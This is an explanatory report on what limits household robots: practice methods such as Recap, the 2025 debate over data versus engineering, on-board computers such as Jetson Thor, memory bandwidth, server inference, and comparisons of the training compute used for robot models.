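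Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, making double espressos and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

The robot had two arms with pincer grippers, three cameras and sensors for the positions of its joints and grippers, but no touch sensing. Its body didn't change during training, so the body can't have caused the failures that practice removed. But Recap also added data, because each attempt produced a new recording. To separate the effect of the method from that of the added data, Amin and colleagues trained another policy on the same robot recordings with a more standard reinforcement learning method. Recap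 did significantly better, which is good evidence that the method itself mattered.

Practice on physical robots is slow. If each espresso takes the full 200 seconds allowed, one robot can make 18 attempts an hour, whereas simulated robots can practise in thousands of virtual environments at once. People also have to judge the attempts. And Recap trains a separate specialist for each task, so practice at making espresso does not directly help a robot fold shirts.

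Physical Intelligence has since reduced that last problem. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a general policy that performs as well as the company's fine-tuned specialist policies. The tasks included coffee, laundry and boxes, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The policy also folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry recordings. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Physical Intelligence News & Updates*, a collection of company announcements, lists another method, RLT, which adapts a robot through a few hours of practice. RLT reportedly makes robots up to three times as fast at jobs such as inserting cables, but the page gives no details of the trials.

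Generalist also uses reinforcement learning, and partly credits it for robots that work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Its GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. GEN-1 also had more data and computing power, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of the improvement.

### Plans, engineering and memory

Brooks thinks robots learn the wrong kind of thing when they learn to go straight from sensor readings to movements. People seem instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Someone unlocking a door lines up the key, pushes until it stops and then turns it. They judge by touch when to go on to the next step and how hard to push.

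Johansson and Westling found that people keep a tighter grip after a slip, which fits this description. A policy that reacted only to the slip would relax its grip as soon as the slipping stopped. But Brooks relies on personal experience and studies of human touch, and doesn't present a robot that works this way. He only tentatively suggests how a robot might represent such a plan.

Newer policies already do part of what he asks. The policy Amin and colleagues trained writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates movements 50 times a second to carry it out. The instruction is a simple plan, but a robot without touch sensors can't use touch to adjust it.

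Goldberg would leave less for the robot to learn. His "good old-fashioned engineering" divides a job into modules that engineers can test, repair and replace separately. One module might calculate the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place, and another might find a path that avoids obstacles. Engineers can solve both problems with geometry and physics, without collecting demonstrations.

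Engineers can greatly reduce what a robot has to learn by writing the program that moves its arm. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers for each command, so a four-second reach at 50 commands a second takes 1,400 numbers. If the motion is programmed, the learned part only has to choose where to grasp, at what angle and how wide to open the gripper, which takes seven numbers in all. Comparing these counts exaggerates the difference, because consecutive commands are nearly the same, but it shows why a package-sorting robot can manage with less data.

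Goldberg says that his company Ambi succeeded by combining such modules with learned models, and that he has been told the same about Waymo. This approach helps less with a shirt, which has no fixed shape to use in calculations. He also agrees with Sutton that learned models will eventually surpass conventional engineering. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he calls engineering a way to "bootstrap the data collection process", so his case for engineering is partly about data.

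Memory is another weakness. A robot that cooks a meal has to know whether it has already added the salt, and the current camera image may not show this. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a system with short-term and long-term memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Understanding AI reports that the system can remember up to 15 minutes by compressing earlier observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to handle longer plans while robotics companies focus on tasks of five to ten minutes. That division may not work well, because people often discover something during one step that changes the whole plan.

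Human workers remember what happened this morning and also get better at the job, but robots seldom improve while they work. Even Recap relies on engineers to retrain the original general policy in each round of practice, using all the recordings so far, because the policy can drift if training continues from the latest version.

### The 2025 debate

In May 2025 the field's largest research conference closed in Atlanta with a debate, chaired by Goldberg, on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of it in Science Robotics that August, titled *Data will solve robotics and automation*. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, published by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where three of the speakers work, summarises the arguments.

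Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere, and that no such model can capture a task like folding laundry. The best evidence came from Tedrake, whose team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples that varied in size and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

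Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, robots may work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard pointed out that robot data is scarce and that the tasks robots have to do vary endlessly. Park added that engineers can use principles of motion and force to decide what data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining such models with learning from data. He described robots that were trained only on raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

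Kaelbling's argument is strongest for safety, since a designer can sometimes prove that a controller will stay within a limit but can't test a learned policy in every situation. Tedrake's apple example is a better guide to what will make robots more capable, because in MIT's account nobody on the other side described a robot that handles soft or irregular objects as well without learning from data. But his example doesn't show that copying demonstrations is enough, and he said robotics will probably need both data and models.

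In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour planning and separate modules says he is now convinced that learning from data will eventually work better. He attributes the change to cheap robot arms and hand-held recording devices, which let many more people collect data. He still expects human demonstrations to run out, after which robots will have to improve through their own practice.

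### A separate answer, or the data answer again?

A better method and more data can look like the same thing. Whether they really are depends on how the method helps. Generalist fits its results with a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to the amount of training data:

error = (C ÷ D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, and C and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If a new method makes each hour of data count double, the error falls as much as it would with twice the data. The method is then the better choice if it costs less than buying the extra data.

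A method that raises α, by contrast, reduces how much the data must grow to cut the error by a given fraction. Suppose α is 0.1. Halving the error then takes 1,024 times as much data. If a new method raises α to 0.2, it takes only 32 times as much. This improvement isn't equivalent to a fixed number of extra hours of data, because the benefit grows with the size of the collection. To find out which kind of improvement a method brings, researchers would have to compare it with the old one on several amounts of the same data.

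Learning efficiency can also come from data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the network doesn't change. Across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded an average of 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations for each task and ten small training updates, the average rose to 83%.

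The model's ability to learn from single examples appeared during more than eight months of training on recordings of people, though Generalist hadn't designed it to learn this way. The company describes the demonstration as close to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". This supports the data view, since a large store of general experience seems to reduce the training each new task needs. Adults who pick up a skill from one demonstration also draw on decades of experience. But Generalist changed the model's design and training methods during the same period, so the data may not be the only cause. The tasks were short and simple, and the company says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those learned through further training.

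Dyna Robotics makes a stronger claim for data. It reports in a press release that more pretraining alone, with the same task-specific data, raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. But training compute probably rose along with the data.

The methods view differs most from the data view when it comes to practice. More recordings of skilled people won't include the mistakes a policy itself makes, so a robot has to act to find them, and its developers need a method that can learn from failures. The two views are much harder to separate when it comes to coping with new homes and objects, where the best evidence so far comes from experiments that added more varied data.

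In a test at Physical Intelligence, the learning method Recap beat another method on the same robot recordings. In a separate test, the company added recordings from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, to the pretraining of a closely related policy. Missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%. So neither the learning method nor the amount of data can have been the only limit on these robots.

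## Whether robots carry enough computing power to act like people

In 2004 Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 100 trillion (10^14) operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2030. Some robots already carry a computer with a higher rating. Nvidia says 1X, Boston Dynamics and Amazon Robotics are using its Jetson Thor, which has an advertised peak of 2,070 trillion. This doesn't rule out a lack of on-board compute as a reason robots struggle with laundry, because the advertised figure is generous and a robot's computer often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic.

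### What counts as an operation

Nvidia's figure is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. Nvidia also assumes that half of a network's weights, or parameters, are zero. The chip skips those multiplications, but Nvidia still counts them. Nvidia advertised 800 trillion operations a second when it announced Thor in 2024. According to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*, the higher figure depends on dropping from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

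The speeds in the table come from *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) and *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The module's price is $4,999, as of July 2026.

| Type of arithmetic | Trillion operations a second, at most | Compared with Moravec's estimate | Price of 100 trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 2,070 | 21 times | $240 |
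| 4-bit | 1,035 | 10 times | $480 |
| 8-bit | 517 | 5 times | $970 |
| 16-bit | 258 | 2.6 times | $1,940 |
| 32-bit | 8.1 | 0.08 times | $61,700 |

Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose processor, which can compare values and choose between steps as well as multiply. The closest equivalent in Thor is its main processor, with 14 cores running at 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes four instructions a cycle, the processor reaches about 146,000 MIPS, roughly 1/700 of Moravec's figure for the brain. But this comparison is too strict, because robot policies consist mostly of multiplication and addition, which Thor's graphics processor does much faster.

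The 8-bit and 16-bit rows probably give the fairest comparison. Xu and colleagues compared the movements that two policies produced at different precisions, using a score that equals 1 when the movements are in exactly the same proportions. The score stayed at 0.998 or higher with 8-bit weights but fell as low as 0.93 with 4-bit weights. At 8-bit and 16-bit precision, Thor has roughly three to five times the computing power Moravec thought necessary, but less than Carlsmith's main estimate of 10^15 operations per second.

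At 8-bit precision, Moravec's price forecast came true about four years early, counting only the cost of the module. Nvidia launched the module at $2,999 in August 2025, but its price has since risen. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that observers blame the rise on more expensive memory.

### Robot computers in 2026

The table lists the computers that Nvidia and Tesla make for robots. The Thor figures come from Nvidia's datasheet and its announcement of the T3000, and the AI4 figures come from SemiAnalysis.

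| Computer | Advertised or estimated speed, trillion operations a second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 watts |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | 1,200 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 watts |
| Jetson Thor T3000, due in early 2027 | 865 | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | About half the T5000's |
| Tesla AI4, one chip | 122 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | About 160 watts for a board with two |
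| Tesla AI5, unconfirmed | 2,000–2,500 | Up to 144 GB | 768–1,536 GB/s | 150–250 watts in normal use |

Tesla has not published exact specifications for AI5, the chip it plans to put in its Optimus robots. ETN's *Joko tämä piiri tekee Teslasta täysautomaattisen?* collects the unofficial figures, including a possible peak power of 800 watts. Tom's Hardware estimated the memory bandwidth from a photograph showing 12 memory packages around the chip. Elon Musk has claimed that AI5 is up to 40 times better than AI4 by some measures, but Tesla hasn't explained which ones, according to ETN. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* reports his claim that one AI5 has five times the useful computing power of two AI4 chips.

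Power use limits how much computing hardware a robot can carry. The 60-kilogram robot in the earlier battery example used 480 watts and ran for 2.1 hours. An extra 130 watts for Thor would cut that to 1.6 hours. Adding an RTX 5090 instead, a desktop graphics processor that can draw 575 watts, would cut it to less than an hour.

### Waiting for memory

A policy's weights are in memory chips next to the processor. The processor can hold only a small part of them at a time, so it has to fetch them again whenever it runs the network. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch each second, which sets a minimum time for each pass through the network:

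shortest time for one pass = size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Thor needs about 26 milliseconds (7 ÷ 273 seconds) for each pass through a network with 7 billion one-byte weights, the size of Helix's larger network, so it can make at most 39 passes a second. A network ten times as large takes 256 milliseconds a pass.

| Computer | Passes a second, 7 billion weights | Passes a second, 70 billion weights |
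|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4, one chip | 32 | Too large for its memory |
| Jetson Thor | 39 | 3.9 |
| Tesla AI5, estimated | 110–219 | 11–22 |
| Nvidia B100, a data-centre chip | 1,143 | 114 |

The arithmetic can take much less time than fetching the weights. When a network processes a single token, it performs about two operations for each weight, or 14 billion in total. At its 8-bit peak, Thor could do that in 0.03 milliseconds, so fetching the weights would take nearly a thousand times as long. The gap is smaller for camera images, because the network turns each one into hundreds of tokens and can use a weight on all of them after fetching it once.

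Thor has to perform about 1,900 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its 8-bit circuits fully busy. Xu and colleagues found that the part of a policy that generates movements performs only 20 to 150 per byte, so those circuits work at 1% to 8% of their peak speed at best. Low precision still helps, mainly because 4-bit weights take up half as much memory as 8-bit ones and Thor can fetch them in half the time.

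Comparisons between chips support the view that memory bandwidth limits the speed of robot policies more than arithmetic does. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that one policy needs at least 340 milliseconds on Thor but only 108 on an RTX 5090. Thor has the higher peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, but the RTX 5090 has more than six times the memory bandwidth.

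Nvidia's upcoming T3000 has less than half the peak arithmetic speed of the T5000 but the same memory bandwidth, and Nvidia says it achieves "similar inference performance" on robot policies and language models. If so, more than half of the T5000's arithmetic capacity adds little speed on these models. Thor also has 7.5 times the advertised peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's previous robot computer, Orin, but in Maheshwari's tests it ran the robot policy GR00T N1.5 only 2.7 times as fast.

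Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, also estimated the size of the brain's memory. He allowed one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes in total. Thor has about 1/780 as much memory. He also observed that computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so they could run through all of it in about a second. To read 100 terabytes in a second, a computer would need about 370 times Thor's bandwidth. This estimate is cruder than the one he based on the retina, since the brain may not use all its connections every second, but it shows that a robot's computer can match the brain in arithmetic and still fall far short in memory.

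### Fewer passes and better software

Designers can make a policy faster by reducing how often it fetches its weights. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shortest possible delay for π0, a Physical Intelligence policy with 2.7 billion parameters. On Thor, processing the images takes 6 milliseconds, running the language model takes 20, and generating the movements takes 26. The network that generates the movements has only 0.3 billion parameters, but it starts from random movements and refines them in ten steps, so Thor has to fetch the network's weights ten times.

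These calculations assume perfect software. On a desktop graphics processor, a carefully written version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the calculated speed. Ordinary software is much slower. Xu and colleagues cut the delay of the later policy π0.5 on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds, partly by using 4-bit weights and partly by combining about 13,000 graphics processor jobs into 15. They also cut the delay of another policy, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, from 119 to 46 milliseconds. Thor spent 39% of those 46 milliseconds preparing images and text on its main processor, and a faster graphics processor would not shorten that step.

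Xu and colleagues also measured the delay of 18 freely available policies on Thor with ordinary software, testing one in two versions. The delay ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, but the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation. The slowest policy, VLA-0, outputs its movements as 208 tokens and needs a full pass through its language model for each one. GR00T N1.7 has almost as many parameters but was 53 times as fast.

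### Two speeds, and several movements at once

Helix divides the work between a large network that runs at most nine times a second and a small one that runs 200 times a second. If each weight takes one byte, the two networks together need about 79 gigabytes of data a second. Running the large network 200 times a second would take 1,400 gigabytes a second, about five times what Thor can supply. The small network can respond quickly to new camera images, but the instructions it gets from the large one may be up to a seventh of a second old.

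This arrangement saves less when the fast part still has a lot of computing to do. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would raise π0's rate on Thor only from 19 to 28 times a second, because the fast part would still process new images and refine the movements ten times. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which describes a policy for drones, reports a similar division of work on the older Orin. The policy chose a steering action in 51 milliseconds but took about 150 to 165 milliseconds to describe the scene.

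A policy can also predict a batch of movements in one call. If the robot makes 20 movements a second, a batch of 50 lasts 2.5 seconds, so even a slow policy has time to prepare the next batch. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 10 of the 19 versions could supply 20 movements a second on Thor.

The disadvantage is that the robot may not react to anything that happens during the batch. People tighten their grip within 0.08 seconds of a slip. A robot that drops an object one second into a 2.5-second batch may carry on for another 1.5 seconds as if it were still holding it. Designers can make the robot use only the first part of each batch and then look again, as GR00T N1.7 does after 8 of its 16 movements. The computer then has to run the policy more often.

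### Running the policy on a server

A robot can also send its camera images to a more powerful computer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long π0 would take to respond, including the time to send images and receive movement commands.

| Where the policy runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, inside the robot | None | 53 milliseconds |
| B100 in a nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 milliseconds |
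| B100 in a nearby server | 5G | 28 milliseconds |
| B100 in a nearby server | 4G | 73 milliseconds |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 milliseconds |

With a good connection, a nearby server is therefore faster than the robot's own computer. It can also run much larger policies. Thor would run a 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 only about twice a second, while a B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter version nearly ten times a second. Splitting a policy between the robot and a server is usually slower than running all of it on the robot, because the server has to send back the language model's intermediate results. Over 5G, that step alone takes 258 milliseconds.

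When a robot relies on a server, the delay depends on the connection, which may fail. A robot that loses its connection while carrying a pan still has to stay upright, so balance and emergency stops need to run on board even if a server selects its next action. Owners may also object to sending pictures of their homes to a server.

### Does a faster computer make a robot more capable?

Computing delays explain only part of why robots are slow. If a robot made 20 movements a second and stopped to compute after every ten, the pauses would make a task take 64% longer with the ordinary version of π0.5 and 9% longer with the fastest one. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, so most of the difference must have other causes, such as slow demonstrations or repeated attempts.

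Delay could still cause failures, but many simulated tests cannot show this because the simulator waits for the policy to choose each movement. VLA-0 reports strong results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, where the robot makes only one movement before the policy runs again. On Thor with ordinary software, the policy would need about two minutes to produce one second of movement. That is too slow to catch a slipping glass, but a simulated glass doesn't fall while the policy is running. Researchers could measure how many failures delay causes by running the same policy with and without these pauses and comparing the success rates.

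Experiments with training data give better evidence that on-board computing power is not the main limit. In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues more than doubled a robot's score by training its policy on more video, without giving the robot a faster computer. The computer running the weaker policy could therefore have run a much better one. Lin and colleagues likewise improved performance in new places by varying the training demonstrations.

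Robots linked to powerful computers are not obviously more capable either. Physical Intelligence's π0 policy ran on a server near the robot, according to Jiang and colleagues. The company could have used a network many times larger than one suited to Thor, but π0 has only 2.7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that more computing power wouldn't have helped, because the company may have wanted a policy that could later run inside a robot. In Anthropic's experiments, general-purpose language models running on remote computers were worse at steering a robot arm than a vision-language-action model. But the language models had not been trained to control robots, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of computing power.

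There is also some evidence that larger policies do better, from earlier work cited by both Jiang and colleagues and *rMuscle* (2026), which presents a way to speed up policies. Even with that speed-up, three current policies ran only 13 to 20 times a second on Thor, so a policy several times larger might be too slow for quick corrections. If a chore requires the extra parameters, then on-board compute limits robots that cannot rely on a server.

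Memory of past events is another likely limit. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 would run about eight times a second on Thor if it used 100 earlier moments, but only 1.3 times a second with 1,000. At ten moments a second, 1,000 moments cover less than two minutes, too short a time to cook a meal. Physical Intelligence's text summaries avoid much of this computation, but they may leave out a detail that later matters.

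Self-driving cars are a clearer case of an on-board computer that was too weak. In 2016, Tesla began claiming that all its new cars had the equipment to drive themselves. The Turkish article *Musk, HW3 Araçlara Yeni AI5 Yükseltmesini Düşünüyor* reports that Musk later accepted that the older HW3 computer could not support unsupervised driving. It puts HW3's memory bandwidth at an eighth of the newer AI4's, while SemiAnalysis puts it at nearly a third. But cars with AI4 still need a supervising driver, so the faster computer did not remove every obstacle. Driving also leaves less time to react than folding laundry does.

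To test most directly whether computing power limits a robot, researchers would run the same policy in the same body on a slow computer, a fast computer and a server, and count the chores it completes. They would need to test policy size separately, by training small and large policies on the same data and running both without delay, because a faster chip may improve a policy's reactions without improving its decisions.

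Tesla could run such a test when it puts AI5 in Optimus, which it expects to do around April 2027. 胡 (2026) reports in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* that the chip will have about ten times the computing power of AI4. Musk said in the same earnings call that much of the AI work remains unfinished, and that Tesla has no large fleet of robots to collect training data as its cars do. If Tesla changes the policy and the chip at the same time, any improvement in Optimus could come from either.

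## Whether more training compute would help with today's data

Some companies that develop robot models also train the world's largest AI models, so they could use far more compute to train robot models than they do. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest robot models typically used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields.

### A hundredfold gap

Epoch AI looked for models that had handled objects on a physical robot and was able to estimate training compute for 26 of them. It fitted a trend line to the compute of the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they came out. It then fitted a second line to frontier models, the leading AI models of any kind, selected in the same way since 2018. In August 2025 the frontier line was about 100 times higher than the robot line.

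The robot line rises about 4.5-fold a year and the frontier line about 5-fold. At these rates, robot models were roughly three years behind, at the level frontier models had reached in autumn 2022. Because there are so few robot models, the 90% range for their line spans a factor of about 20, so the gap could be from about 20-fold to 400-fold. It seems to be on the large side, since no robot model from 2025 reached the robot line. The table compares six of the 26 with Grok 4, the largest AI model on the list, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

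| Robot model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 times as much |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 880 times |
| Helix | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 5,700 times |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 8,200 times |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 860 times |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted for robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 360 times |

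These totals depend on Epoch AI's counting rule, which includes the full training history of every network whose parameters affect the robot's actions. For example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 started from the vision-language model PaLI-X-55B, so its total includes the training of that model and of the two older networks used to build it.

Under this rule, PaLM-SayCan's total training compute is the same as Epoch AI's figure for PaLM, the language model inside it, so any training on robot data was too small to change the total. The rule makes sense for measuring everything that helps the robot, because knowledge from text and images improves its perception and planning. But the total doesn't show how little computation goes into learning from robot recordings.

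Epoch AI examined robot-specific training compute separately for 10 of the 26 models. The largest figure was about 10^23 FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. That is about a sixth of the model's total training compute, and Nvidia had already added synthetic and simulated examples to the training data. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as the robot-specific part of GR00T N1.5's training.

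Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia appear on both of Epoch AI's lists. They could have trained with more compute if that reliably made robots better. Epoch AI infers that current conditions limit how much compute developers can use effectively, and suggests that scarce data and the robots' hardware may both contribute.

The test is evidence that compute isn't the limit, but it can't show which input is scarce, because a poor learning method would leave computers idle just as a lack of data would. Epoch AI bases its conclusion about data on correspondence with robotics experts and on public comments, such as a 2024 conference talk that compared robot datasets with the one used to train GPT-2. The argument also provides little evidence about Figure and Physical Intelligence, which appear only on the list of robot models and may not have had idle computers.

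### Other reasons for small training runs

The training runs on the robot list are cheap. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $210,000. A company may still have a better use for its chips, such as a chatbot that already has paying customers.

Ten times as much compute would cost $2.1 million, a small sum for an industry that attracted nearly $12 billion of investment in 2026. Matching Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion. Competition from other products could explain why robot models are so much smaller than Grok 4, but it hardly explains why robot-specific training stopped at 10^23 FLOP. Failed experiments make the true cost several times higher, but probably not high enough to change this conclusion. At the $10 hourly wage assumed earlier, $210,000 would also pay for 21,000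 hours of recordings.

Developers also keep policies small so that robots can react in time, and a smaller network needs less training compute per example. RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, is still the largest robot policy listed in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026). Physical Intelligence's π0, which came out 15 months after RT-2, had less than a tenth as many parameters and used about a ninth of the compute.

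Speed is only part of the explanation, because a developer can train a large network and then train a small one to copy it. A large network can also run fairly fast on a server. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy around a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy takes 0.22 seconds to produce a batch of movements on four data-centre chips, less than twice as long as a version built around a 2-billion-parameter model. It is this fast because the DeepSeek model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and because the policy reads the model's internal results once per batch instead of using generated text.

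Some large training runs may be missing from the comparison. Epoch AI left out models whose compute it couldn't estimate to within a factor of about 30, including Google's Gemini Robotics. This omission matters because Google DeepMind has both robots and enormous computers. If Gemini Robotics contains a full-size Gemini model, the counting rule would add all of that model's training compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much as the largest of the 26 robot models. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news in July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger robot training runs, but a company could have kept one secret.

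The count also excludes compute that developers use to simulate robots or generate training data. Nvidia used its Cosmos world models, which predict video of what will happen next, to generate training examples for GR00T N1. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than 20 times GR00T N1's total. Even with that compute included, GR00T N1's total would be about one-seventieth of the frontier line for August 2025.

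The hundredfold figure is therefore quite uncertain, mainly because developers can build a policy on a huge language model and add all of that model's training compute at once. The robot-specific figure is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia could have afforded to train on the same robot data for ten times as long and presumably would have if it had expected a large improvement.

### Why compute loses value when data is fixed

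For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to Potter, trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training should have taken 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.1 × 10^23.

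A developer with a fixed set of recordings can use more compute by training a larger network or by training on the same recordings more times. Suppose a policy with 5 billion parameters is trained on 20,000 hours of recordings, using one moment from each second. Each moment takes up 212 tokens, the typical input length for the smaller networks that Yu and colleagues tested in simulated kitchens. The recordings contain about 15 billion tokens, and one pass takes about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

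| Compute to use up | Passes with 5 billion parameters | Parameters needed to use it in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (largest robot-specific run) | 220 | 1.1 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.1 million | 5,500 trillion |

Using ten moments a second would cut the number of passes tenfold, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so the network would learn little more from each pass. A developer who wanted to use as much compute on these recordings as was used to train Grok 4 would have to repeat them an unreasonable number of times or build an impractically large network.

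A network that sees the same examples too many times starts to memorise them and gets worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Xiaomi trained a 5-billion-parameter policy on four amounts of data, up to about 20,000 hours. With roughly 2,500 or 5,000 hours, its errors on unseen recordings fell and then rose, and Xiaomi stopped both runs early. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling. In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern with video of people. More recordings therefore make extra compute useful for longer. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also found that policies were still improving with more data at 20,000 hours of robot recordings.

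However, a policy may still benefit from many more passes over the same data. Yu and colleagues trained two policies on only five demonstrations of each task in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, and varied the number of training steps. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly based on 640 examples.

| Training steps | Success, 2-billion-parameter model | Success, 552-billion-parameter model |
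|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.4% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 | 39.4% | 77.4% |
| 10,000 | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| 40,000 | 69.6% | Not reported |

Twenty times as much training more than doubled the smaller policy's success rate without any new data. On a set of longer tasks, it rose from 10.4% to 55.2%. This is clear evidence that too little training compute can limit a policy even when data is very scarce. But the last doubling of training added only two percentage points on LIBERO-Goal, and the larger policy gained nothing after the first 2,000 steps. The tests also used the same simulated tasks as the demonstrations, so memorising the demonstrations may have done less harm than in an unfamiliar home.

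### Larger networks on the same recordings

Until recently, few robotics researchers studied compute at all. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the number of parameters or the training compute. Only about one paper in eight included such an experiment. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three measurements:

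failure rate = (constant ÷ resource)^exponent + a floor

The resource is whatever the researchers increased, and the floor is the share of failures that no increase removes. A larger exponent means failures fall faster as the resource increases. The figures in the last column are optimistic because they ignore the floor.

| Resource | Typical (median) exponent | Number of curves | Increase needed to halve failures |
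|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 131 | 24 times |
| Parameters | 0.172 | 34 | 56 times |
| Compute | 0.105 | 24 | 736 times |

By this estimate, closing the hundredfold gap would remove only 38% of failures. A robot that failed 44% of the time, as Figure's did in its September trial, would still fail about 27% of the time.

The compute figure has the weakest support of the three. All 24 curves come from one paper, which is directly relevant to training with fixed data because it varied the number of passes through the same data. However, its largest run took 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, about one nine-thousandth of the compute used for GR00T N1.5's robot-specific training. Most of the curves also concern fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a policy that has already had general training. The four curves for general training had a typical exponent of 0.242. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in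 compute would cut the failure rate from 44% to about 14%. Sartor and Thompson's analysis is therefore stronger evidence that returns diminish than of how quickly they diminish.

Generalist makes the strongest claim for larger networks. In November 2025 it reported that versions of its GEN-0 policy with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. It calls this failure ossification, a term from language-model research for networks that can no longer absorb new information. Researchers had seen ossification in language models with around 10 million parameters, a hundredth as many as the smaller GEN-0 versions. Generalist suggests that a network needs to be larger for skilled movement than for language before it can benefit from a very large dataset, and connects this with Moravec's paradox.

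This is the company's own result, based on recordings it collected. The company reports compute only relative to the 7-billion-parameter version, so nobody can place the runs on Epoch AI's scale. It also compares the networks by how accurately they predict the next movement in a withheld task, but doesn't report how often a robot succeeded with each size of network.

Xiaomi trained networks with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of recordings, gave them the same further training for robots, and had them control physical robots in four household tasks in places they hadn't seen. They succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials, respectively. By the formula, the largest used about four times as much compute as the smallest for each pass, so this is close to an addition test for training compute. The test is imperfect because each network started from a vision-language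 model, and the larger ones may have already learned more from text and images.

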